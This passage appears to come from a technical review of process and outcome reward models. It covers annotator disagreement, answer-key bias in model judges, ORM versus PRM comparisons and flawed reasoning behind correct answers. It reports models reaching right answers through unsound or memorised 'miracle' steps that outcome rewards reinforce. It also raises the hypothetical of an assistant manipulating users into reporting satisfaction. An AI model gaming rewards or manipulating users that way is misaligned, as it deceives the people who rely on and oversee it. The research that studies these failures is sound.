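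We can't tell from these figures whether annotators agree more easily on decisive errors than on first false statements. The agent studies have higher agreement than the physics study, but they filtered their runs or gave annotators more help. Kappa also depends on how many steps there are to choose from and how evenly the labels are spread.

### Why annotators disagree

Difficulty and length both seem to affect agreement, but the studies do not separate them. Qi and colleagues' coding runs were more technical than their customer-service runs and four times as long. A longer run gives annotators more errors to choose from. In the 50 runs where the team marked every local error, they found an average of 7.6 per run, and the number rose with length. Only one error in each run was decisive, and the agent later repaired 62% of the others.

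Exploration, in which a model tries an approach and abandons it when it fails, was the largest source of disagreement in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot. The researchers decided that a discarded approach is not an error, but that a false claim made while trying it is. Wang and colleagues used a more lenient rule, under which annotators marked an error only once the agent had committed to a wrong direction, even if some of its earlier ideas were incorrect.

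Suppose a coding agent is looking for a bug and wrongly claims that a function is never called. It then checks, finds that the function is called, and fixes a different part of the program. The false claim is an error under Yeadon and colleagues' rule but not under Wang and colleagues' rule, because the agent had not yet settled on an explanation.

Annotators also disagree when they have different ideas of how much an error has to matter to count. To clarify their definition, Yeadon and colleagues gave annotators an example in which step 2 uses the wrong starting height and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. The correct label is step 2 because it contains the first false claim, but an annotator looking for the cause of the wrong answer would choose step 7.

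This difference affects most of the trace errors in their data. Of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step, eight had errors that the model either repaired or made in an approach it later abandoned. Seven contained false side remarks, and seven more had numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the answer. Only two had a serious flaw in the main argument. An annotator who ignored harmless errors could reasonably accept the other 22.

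Annotators can also disagree because of how a solution is divided into steps. Suppose line 4 of the fraction solution had ended with "now double the 3x and keep the 7", and line 5 had been 5x = 6x − 7. Two annotators who found the same mistake might mark different steps, one choosing the faulty plan in line 4 and the other the faulty equation in line 5.

Some of the disagreement in the physics pilot was probably of this kind. Agreement rose from 43.4% to 64.3% when a difference of one step counted as agreement, so about 37% of the disagreements were between neighbouring steps. Some of these would happen by chance, since two people who choose different steps at random choose neighbours 20% of the time in a ten-step solution and 29% of the time in a seven-step one.

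### What happens when the judge knows the answer

Annotators often know the right answer before they look for the wrong step. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a reference solution, as did Li and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues gave annotators the final answer because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. Qi and colleagues' annotators saw the full task specification and details of why the attempt had failed.

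Knowing the correct answer can help a judge find an error, but it can also affect how the judge reads the steps. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by asking language models to find the first false step in the physics solutions. When eight models received the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions in which they found an error rose by 30 percentage points on average. There was no sign of improvement on solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step, where the estimated change was −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3).

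When the models knew the answer, they named the exact step where the error occurred in 38% of the flawed solutions, up from 26% without the answer. But they also marked a step after the first error more often, in 35% of cases, up from 21%. The researchers suggest that the models may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, although the experiment does not establish this.

Seven models then judged the same 82 solutions, all with wrong final answers, under two prompts. One prompt gave the true answer, and the other gave the solution's own wrong answer and described it as known to be correct. The models reported errors 66 percentage points less often with the false answer than with the true one, and 39 points less often than with no answer.

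The false answer even made models abandon correct diagnoses. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error without seeing any answer. It then accepted the solution as free of errors in only two of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 (55%) when given the matching false answer.

In the reverse swap, the researchers took 50 sound solutions with correct answers and told the models that a different, wrong answer was correct. The models reported errors 58 percentage points more often than when they were given the true answer. In 83% of the newly rejected cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. Using these verdicts as step labels would penalize correct steps.

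More capable models also reported errors in fewer of the flawed solutions when they were given the matching false answer. The rate fell from 84% without an answer to 27% with it for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 83% to 19% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

Wrong answer keys also occur outside experiments. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged that 16 had incorrect or physically unsound reference answers. Giving several judges the same wrong answer may lead them to misidentify the same step as the error, so high agreement does not guarantee accurate labels.

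The experiment tested language models, and human annotators may react less strongly. But Yeadon and colleagues note a similar risk in their own labels. They had access to the reference answers when they made the final decisions, which could have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in solutions with correct answers.

### Reducing disagreement

Written rules can remove disagreements about what counts as an error, but they need to cover exploration, harmless errors and mistakes that the model later repairs. Wang and colleagues' three experts each drafted criteria and combined them into one guideline before anyone labelled the data. Li and colleagues added a rule that unclear cases, such as a partly correct change to a program, count as incorrect. Such a rule makes labels more consistent, but training on those labels may teach a model to avoid partly useful steps.

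A majority vote can correct occasional mistakes by individual annotators. Suppose each solution has one right label, each annotator finds it 66% of the time, and wrong choices never coincide. Two annotators then agree about 44% of the time, roughly as in the physics pilot. With three annotators, at least two find the right step in 73% of the solutions, and the other 27% have no majority. Qi and colleagues found no majority for 24 of their 110 coding runs (22%) and left them out. Leaving such cases out of training gives cleaner labels but loses some of the most difficult failures.

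With adjudication, another person decides the label, so these cases are kept. The adjudicator in the physics study did not know whether a proposed label came from a physicist or the models, which reduces the risk of favouring one side. But the final label may still depend heavily on one person's judgement.

Researchers can also count a label as correct if it is within one step of the reference, but this raises the scores of random guesses too. When Yeadon and colleagues applied this tolerance to the model judges working without an answer, the judges' average score rose by 11 percentage points, while the score expected from random placement rose by 14. After a correction for chance, the exact and tolerant scores were almost the same, at 0.199 and 0.201. The tolerance is also of limited use in training, because the trainer still has to decide which step to penalize.

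Soft labels avoid that choice by keeping the disagreement in the data. If one annotator marks line 4 as the first error and two mark line 5, a PRM can learn that the solution has a two-thirds probability of being sound through line 4 and is unsound by line 5. This works best when the step itself is ambiguous. When the four annotators whom Uesato and colleagues removed disagreed with others, they had typically made errors, which soft labels would have passed on to the model.

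## Do step labels train a better checker from the same number of solutions?

Step labels cost more than outcome labels, and annotators often disagree about them, so they are worth collecting only if they produce a clearly better model. The most direct test is to compare how well an ORM and a PRM pick out correct solutions.

### Solutions, labels or hours

Which kind of label trains the better checker can depend on what the comparison holds equal, such as the number of solutions or the work of labeling them. Suppose there are 1,000 failed attempts at the fraction problem, all with the first error in line 5. A program can assign 1,000 outcome labels by comparing answers. To label the steps up to the first error, people have to read and mark 5,000 lines. Rollout labels require no human reading, but at eight continuations for each of the six lines, the completer has to generate 48,000 continuations.

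If each solution has five labeled steps, 1,000 solutions provide 5,000 step labels but only 1,000 outcome labels. When both checkers are trained on 5,000 labels instead, the one trained on outcome labels gets five times as many solutions. If both get the same hours of human work, outcome labels are almost unlimited wherever a program can check the answer. Where no program can, the two kinds of label take about as much work as each other, since a person has to look for the first mistake either way.

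### Best-of-N selection on competition mathematics

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned checkers from GPT-4 and tested them by best-of-N selection. A generator model writes N solutions to a problem, the checker scores them, and only the final answer of the highest-scoring solution counts. The generator is the same for every checker, so any difference in accuracy comes from the checker.

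Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, the PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as that number increased, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores highly.

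The PRM's score for a solution was calculated by multiplying its step probabilities, which slightly favours short solutions. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a six-step solution scores 0.74 and a twelve-step solution scores 0.54. Using the lowest step probability instead avoids this, but accuracy was almost the same, at 77.6%.

The PRM's training set, PRM800K, had 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, or about 1.2 million if they covered the same 12,000 problems. By that estimate, the PRM did better with about a sixteenth as many solutions and two thirds as many labels. But its labels took far more human hours, because a program had graded the ORM's solutions.

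The researchers could not simply train the ORM on PRM800K's solutions because they had chosen most of them for their wrong answers, so the sample would have been badly skewed. Adding randomly sampled solutions did not improve the ORM.

### The same solutions with different labels

For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller checkers, whose base models had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled each set in three ways:

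- The large PRM marked each step up to the first error. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.
- The large PRM marked the whole solution, which counted as correct only if every step passed the same test.
- A program marked the whole solution by its final answer.

At every training set size, the checkers trained on step labels were the best at picking from 500 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large PRM produced clearly better checkers than outcome labels from the answer check, probably because the answer check accepts solutions with trace errors. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's outcome labels the more relevant comparison. Comparing them with the step labels isolates the value of locating the error, since both sets of labels come from the same judgements.

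This is the clearest evidence that step labels train a better checker from the same number of solutions. It also helps to explain why Uesato and colleagues, who had far fewer step labels, found similar final-answer accuracy with both methods. The curves suggest that a small set of step labels and a large set of outcome labels produce similar checkers.

But a single model supplied all the labels, so there was no disagreement between annotators. Human disagreement would probably hurt step labels more than outcome labels, which only require judging whether a solution contains an error. In the physics pilot, annotators agreed on that far more often than on where the error was.

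Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, ran a similar comparison with imperfect labels. They retrained an ORM and a PRM from the same base models on the Math-Shepherd data, whose step labels come from rollouts. The PRM beat the ORM by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points in all 20 best-of-N comparisons, which covered two base models, two sets of problems and five values of N.

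The PRM's advantage was less consistent in beam search, where the checker scores unfinished solutions and the generator continues only the most promising ones. The PRM beat the ORM in 15 of 24 comparisons. This is surprising because beam search depends on judging partial solutions, which only a PRM learns to do.

A third checker combined both kinds of label. It estimates, for each step, the probability h that the solution first goes wrong there, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution is right is then

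(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

where T is the number of steps. For a correct solution, training raises this product. For a failed one, it lowers the product and also raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled step. In the fraction solution, training would raise h₅ and lower h₁ to h₄. This checker beat both the ORM and the PRM in 22 of the 24 beam-search comparisons, so step labels may be more useful when the trainer ties them explicitly to the outcome.

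### Choosing which solutions to label

A trainer can also get more from step labels by labeling wrong solutions that the checker scores highly. These solutions contain mistakes the checker missed, whereas training it on obvious mistakes improves it little.

Lightman and colleagues tested a way to select training solutions. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they selected for each problem, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. From the slopes of the accuracy curves, they estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling.

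The factor counts only labelled solutions. The trainer still has to generate the other candidates, score them, and check their answers to find the wrong ones. The largest selected set, 200 of the 1,000 solutions per problem, also fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because it was less varied. Retraining the small PRM during selection made the process unstable and brought no further improvement.

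### Newer exams

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large checkers on recent exams that the base model could not have seen. These included AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC10 and AMC12 mathematics competitions. Each checker chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
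| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM beat the ORM by about 21 questions overall, but by only three or four on the competition problems, which most resemble the training data. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams, so its training on outcomes transferred poorly to them. The PRM's advantage carried over to chemistry and physics, but these subjects also have short calculations and clear answers.

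### Fourteen subjects

The advantage disappeared in a broader test. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of checker on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. Two were an ordinary ORM and PRM, which only output scores. The other two were generative versions, which write out a check in words before giving a verdict. The generative ORM gives one verdict on the whole solution, and the generative PRM judges each step until it finds an error.

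With PRM800K's human labels, the ordinary PRM picked better mathematics solutions than the ordinary ORM, as in the 2023 experiments. The two were about equal across the 14 subjects. The generative ORM was the best of the four checkers, and the generative PRM was not competitive. The pattern was the same for solutions from four other models.

Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' weaker results partly to noisy labels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps after being shown the correct answer and told to count any contradiction of it as an error. A model that sees the answer can mark the wrong step as the mistake. To test the effect of noise, the researchers randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The ordinary PRM was highly sensitive to the flips, and the generative PRM much less so. Random flips only roughly approximate a labelling model's mistakes, which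 may follow a pattern that a PRM can learn.

The other proposed cause is solution length. A PRM judges every step, so it has more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it rejects at least one step in 11% of correct six-step solutions and in 45% of correct thirty-step ones.

Lee and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically. When a PRM multiplies its step scores, the logarithm of the result is a sum, so the errors in the logarithms add up. If each step's error has a variance of at least σ², and the errors do not cancel out too much, the mean squared error for a solution with T steps is at least

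(σ² − 2γ) × T

where γ limits how much they cancel. The bound is therefore ten times as high for sixty steps as for six. The corresponding bound for an ORM does not depend on length, but only because the theorem assumes that the variance of an ORM's error has a fixed limit. An ORM might also find long solutions harder to judge. And the theorem uses the product of the step scores, while the ordinary PRM in the experiments used the minimum.

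The measurements support the length explanation for only one of the two PRMs. Lee and colleagues correlated the average number of steps in each subject with the checker's improvement over a majority vote. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the ordinary PRM, and positive for the two ORMs.

Long solutions may have hurt the generative PRM mainly because of how its training data were selected. The researchers had a model write the checks and kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. A check of a long solution has to match many step labels, so this filter removed many of the long solutions. It left 94,156 examples for the generative PRM and 171,780 for the generative ORM. The generative PRM was therefore tested on longer solutions than it was trained on, a mismatch that came from the filtering and that step labels do not necessarily cause.

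Long solutions also give a model more chances to correct itself. PRMs in this study learned to treat everything after the first error as wrong, so they tended to reject solutions in which the model corrected its mistake. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Both PRMs did particularly badly on these solutions, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones.

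Whether this counts as a failure depends on the checker's job. The test asked only whether the final answer was right, so a PRM lost points for rejecting a solution that contained a real mistake but reached the right answer. That penalty would be unfair if the PRM's job is to find unsound reasoning, but reasonable if the user needs only the answer. The ORMs' judgments did depend on the reasoning, since their performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

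### Checkers that write out their checks

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that having the checker write out its reasoning may matter more than the kind of label used to train it. Writing out the reasoning uses an ability the base model already has, so the checker has less to learn from the labels.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels, using about 8,000 step labels in total, and fine-tuned other models on these checks. The resulting generative PRM beat an ordinary PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. It led by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench.

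The 8,000 labels probably taught the model more about how to complete a check than how to recognise an error. Before fine-tuning, reasoning models often repeated themselves or tried to solve the problem from scratch, and many never reached a usable verdict. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift F1 by three or four points. Khalifa and colleagues found that fine-tuning made most models much more likely to give a valid verdict.

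Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) used no step labels to train the checker in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TIPS, has a model write a check of a solution, mark each step as right or wrong, and predict whether the whole solution is correct. The model receives a reward of 1 if the final prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Although nobody has checked the step marks, GRPO applies the same advantage to them as to the rest of the response.

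The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions and on picking one of eight solutions. A majority vote among the eight was right 67.8% of the time.

| Training | Written check? | Finding the first error (average F1) | Picking one of eight (average accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| Step labels from rollouts | No | 61.7 | 69.2% |
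| 197,000 outcome labels, implicit step scores | No | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| 3,200 outcome labels, TIPS | Yes | 77.7 | 72.8% |

When the untrained model wrote out its checks, it beat the version trained on rollout labels at both locating errors and picking answers. TIPS then greatly improved its ability to locate errors. With a version of the model designed for longer reasoning, TIPS raised F1 for locating errors from 60.3 to 85.2, but raised accuracy at picking answers only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

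The written check seems to be essential. When Fan and colleagues had the model output only labels, the same training improved F1 by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with a written check. They also give a theoretical explanation, in the form of a lower bound:

information about the steps in the written check ≥ A − B − C

Here A is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model starts writing, B is the uncertainty implied by the model's error rate, and C is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known. Suppose A is one bit, C is zero, and the model's predictions are wrong 10% of the time, which makes B 0.47 bits. The written check must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

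The bound does not explain how the model learns to locate the error. A check that indicated only that there is a mistake somewhere would also carry information about the steps and could satisfy the bound. The evidence that TIPS locates errors comes from the ProcessBench scores.

Training a checker to explain its verdicts does not always improve it. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produced step labels without human labellers or known answers by having a model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained to output only the step verdicts reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, while one trained to explain them as well reached 65.7.

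This PRM had about 63,000 training examples, so it may have had enough data to learn the verdicts directly. The order reversed when Rahman and colleagues trained a policy with rewards from each PRM. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests with the PRM that wrote explanations, and 44.1% with the other.

### False passes and false alarms

An F1 score treats missed errors and wrongly rejected solutions alike, but they affect best-of-N selection differently. In *OC-PRM*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that false passes, where a PRM accepts a wrong step, limit accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. False alarms, where it rejects a correct step, mainly increase the number of samples needed.

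A calculation with whole solutions shows why. Suppose 20% of the generator's solutions are right, and the checker passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass. A random pick from these is right about 69% of the time, however many solutions the generator writes.

If no wrong solutions passed, every pick would be right, even if the checker rejected most of the right solutions. But if it passed only 45% of right solutions instead of 90%, the trainer would need 32 solutions instead of 16 for a 95% chance that at least one right solution passes.

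When false passes are very rare, the only effect of false alarms is that more samples are needed. If the checker still passes 10% of wrong solutions, halving the share of right solutions that pass lowers accuracy from 69% to 53%. Doubling the false passes has the same effect. But raising the false-pass rate by five percentage points lowers accuracy to 60%, while raising the false-alarm rate by five points lowers it only to 68%, because five points is half of the original false-pass rate but a small part of the 90% of right solutions that pass.

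In the Qwen team's experiments with rollout labels, stricter labels rejected more correct steps and made the PRM worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, because the experiments changed the training labels, and a PRM trained on false alarms may not learn well what counts as an error. False alarms also do more harm in long solutions, because one rejected step can cause the whole solution to be rejected.

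To reduce false passes, Agrawal and colleagues turned existing step labels into matched pairs of correct and incorrect steps, which outcome labels could not supply, and trained the process reward model on the comparison. This improved both best-of-N selection and guided beam search without new annotation.

### When step labels pay for a checker

Step labels are most useful for training a checker that has to be fast. Written checks in Fan and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,800 tokens each, so checking 1,860 solutions to one problem, as in the 2023 experiment, would take about 3.4 million tokens. An ordinary PRM scores all the steps of a solution in one pass, without writing anything. Labelling steps can therefore be worthwhile for a trainer who expects to score many solutions, provided that the solutions are fairly short and the labels reliable.

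Step labels are also worthwhile when no program can check the answer, because a person already has to read the solution and can mark the first mistake with little extra work. If the trainer can also choose convincing wrong solutions for people to label, the checker should improve more per hour of reading.

Outcome labels with written checks are the better starting point when answers are easy to check and a capable reasoning model is available. Step labels add the least when the solutions are long, a model supplied the labels, and the user cares only about the final answer.

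Even then, a trainer needs some step labels for testing. When Fan and colleagues trained the older model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on outcomes, it quickly got better at predicting whether solutions were correct, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Outcome scores alone would not have shown that decline.

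## What does training on outcomes alone teach about the steps?

A model trained only on final answers gets no direct information about which of its steps are right. It may still learn to reason well, because sound steps usually lead to right answers. But a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step earns the same reward as a sound one.

### Right answers from wrong steps in grade-school mathematics

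Uesato and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison in 2022, with a 70-billion-parameter language model and the GSM8K word problems. They measured final-answer error (the share of test problems a model gets wrong) and trace error (the share of its correct-answer solutions with at least one wrong step). Two people checked 200 correct-answer solutions from each model for wrong steps.

One version of the model learned by imitating the human solutions in GSM8K. The researchers count this as process supervision because the model learns from every step. Another version started with only five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program kept those with the right final answer, and the model trained on them before starting the next round. The outcome label worked as a filter, so the model did not train on failed solutions.

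At test time, each version generated 96 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Final-answer error was 41.5% for the prompted model before any training, 23.5% for the version trained on outcomes, and 22.3% for the version trained on human solutions. Outcome training nearly matched training on human solutions with only one to four tokens of supervision per question, while a human solution has hundreds. But the outcome-trained version had a trace error of 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the version trained on human solutions.

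The raters often disagreed about these solutions, so the trace error rates are uncertain. Both raters found errors in 7.9% of solutions from the version trained on outcomes and 4.8% from the other version, or about 16 and 10 solutions out of 200. At least one rater found errors in 31.7% and 18.0%, respectively. The version trained on outcomes did worse on both measures, but by only about six solutions on the stricter one.

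The researchers deliberately chose a bad example from the model trained on outcomes. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the model must find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. Because the answer is right, training on the outcome label reinforces the nonsense along with the arithmetic. If the model had written that there are 3 days in a day and multiplied by 3, the answer would have been wrong and the program would have discarded the solution. Outcome training therefore pushes the model to get the numbers right but does little to correct the words around them.

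### A reward model that learned to check steps

Uesato and colleagues also trained an ORM to predict, after each step, whether the finished solution would have the right answer. Although it was trained only on outcome labels, its predictions on 913 steps matched human step labels 85% of the time and outcome labels 77% of the time.

Part of the reason is that an ORM scores each line without the lines that follow it. In the fraction solution, lines 1 to 4 have the step label "correct", but their outcome label is "incorrect" because the final answer is wrong. At line 1, the ORM's input doesn't include the mistake in line 5. If most solutions that begin this way succeed, its best prediction is "correct", which matches the step label.

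But the pattern also held at the last step, when the ORM's input includes the whole solution. The two labels differ there only if the answer is right and an earlier step is wrong, so the ORM must have rejected most such solutions. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a bad step more easily than it can learn to work out the answer and compare it with the solution's.

They then used the ORM for training, keeping whichever of the 96 solutions it scored highest instead of those with the right answer. The table compares this method with the others. The ORM or PRM also helped choose the answers at test time, except in the first two rows.

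| Training | Answers chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error, average of raters | Faulted by both raters | Faulted by either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Outcomes | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
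| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

Training on ORM scores instead of right answers reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels, close to the results with human solutions. But the share of solutions that both raters faulted did not fall (2.1% before and 2.6% after, a difference of about one solution). The whole improvement came from solutions that only one rater faulted, which may have had subtle errors or just unclear wording.

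Sounder steps may also make it easier to tell when a model should not answer. When the researchers let the models skip the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and about threefold for the one trained on outcomes. They suggest that a reward model can estimate confidence from the steps more reliably when fewer right answers come from wrong steps.

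Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a special case. A wrong step rarely helps a model reach the right number, so an ORM can predict the outcome by detecting wrong steps. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might manipulate users into reporting that they are satisfied, and an ORM trained on those reports could learn to score manipulation highly.

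### Rewarding a model for judging outcomes

TIPS, the method that Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, makes deliberate use of this effect by rewarding a model only for its verdict on the whole solution. The researchers' lower bound on the step information in the model's written check combines two inequalities:

information about the outcome in the written check ≥ A − B

information about the steps in the written check ≥ information about the outcome in the check − C

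As before, A is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, B is the uncertainty implied by the model's error rate, and C is the uncertainty that would remain if the step labels were known. The first inequality holds because a model that began uncertain and now predicts well must have gained information from what it wrote. The second holds because at most C bits of that information can be about anything other than the steps.

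Each term corresponds to a way in which the method can fail:

- **The model can guess the outcome without checking.** If it is already right 95% of the time, A is at most 0.29 bits. A written check that leaves the error rate at 5% then need not contain any information about the steps.
- **Training does not improve the predictions.** B stays large, and the bound guarantees little.
- **The steps do not settle the outcome.** In the earlier example, A was one bit, B was 0.47 and C was zero. If even perfect step labels would leave a 20% chance of misjudging the outcome, C is 0.72. The bound is then negative and guarantees nothing.

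Fan and colleagues add a fourth condition, which is not in the formula. A weak model may be unable to write a useful check even when it needs one. They suggest this is why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became worse at locating errors.

Agents test the third condition because they can fail by leaving out a necessary action without taking any step that is clearly wrong. On AgentProcessBench, which asks for the first error in a tool-using run, TIPS raised average accuracy by 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points for three models. The first two models had gained 13.9 and 24.9 F1 points on mathematics. Accuracy and F1 are not directly comparable, but the smaller gains are what we would expect from the bound. The gains also varied by task type, with the third model gaining 17.2 points on one of the four types and losing 3.2 on another.

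The researchers also checked whether ordinary outcome training has the same effect. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for right answers. Its F1 for locating errors in other solutions fell from 63.8 to 62.8, whereas TIPS, which rewards the model for judging solutions, raised it to 77.7. But the outcome training barely improved the model's problem-solving either, since accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.8% on one competition and fell from 36.4% to 33.3% on another. More successful training might have had a larger effect on error-finding.

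A model can also locate an error correctly for the wrong reason. Two annotators with PhD-level training read the TIPS model's checks of 60 solutions. The model had located the first error correctly in 47, but explained it accurately in only 38 of those. In the other nine, much as in the face-mask solution, the verdict was correct but the reasoning was faulty.

### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

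Since 2025, several groups have looked for errors in the reasoning traces of models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and supplies the reward. Most use another language model to judge the reasoning, because there are too many solutions for people to read.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three models before any further training and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions that reached the correct answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on outcomes. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed at about 30% throughout training. These rates depend on how strict the judge model is. The researchers found that many judge models flag trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction, but they used a stronger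 one, Qwen3-32B, for their own measurements.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), human annotators classified the flaws in solutions that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes had written and that reached the correct answer.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
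| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing the right value after confused reasoning | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

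Some of these flaws are much worse than others, but a single rate of flawed reasoning combines them. A student who forgets to check that x is not zero has left a gap in an otherwise good solution, while one who cancels the sixes does not understand fractions.

Miracle steps suggest that the model already had the answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model's solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those where they had other flaws. Chance cannot explain this on competition problems with answers from 0 to 999, where 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The researchers think the model probably memorised some answers during its original training, but they could not inspect the training data to confirm this. Outcome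 training then rewards the model as much for jumping to a remembered answer as for deriving it.

Stronger models were less likely to reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on them. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, four of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. The rates of flawed reasoning would be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose these for being easy to get right by unsound methods.

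A further experiment replaced the outcome reward with scores from a second model, which graded the whole solution against a list of requirements for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

Flawed reasoning also appears in tasks that combine text and images. In one round of training for *ContextRL* (2026), 20,600 of about 230,000 responses (8.9%) had a right answer but mistaken reasoning. These were roughly 15% of the responses with right answers. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that outcome training raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, while the share of responses whose reasoning did not match their answer rose from 6% to 19% in the later part of training. Adding step-level rewards from a PRM hardly helped.

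### Why reasoning can improve while flaws persist

Outcome training can still favour sound reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for GRPO under two assumptions: that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, and that the group of rollouts is large and includes both right and wrong answers. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are:

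sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Suppose 30% of rollouts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. Then 48% of all rollouts have right answers. GRPO gives each rollout with a right answer an advantage of +1.04 and each with a wrong answer −0.96, regardless of the reasoning. Because sound rollouts are right more often, their average advantage is +0.84, compared with −0.36 for flawed rollouts. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely, even though it also reinforces every flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

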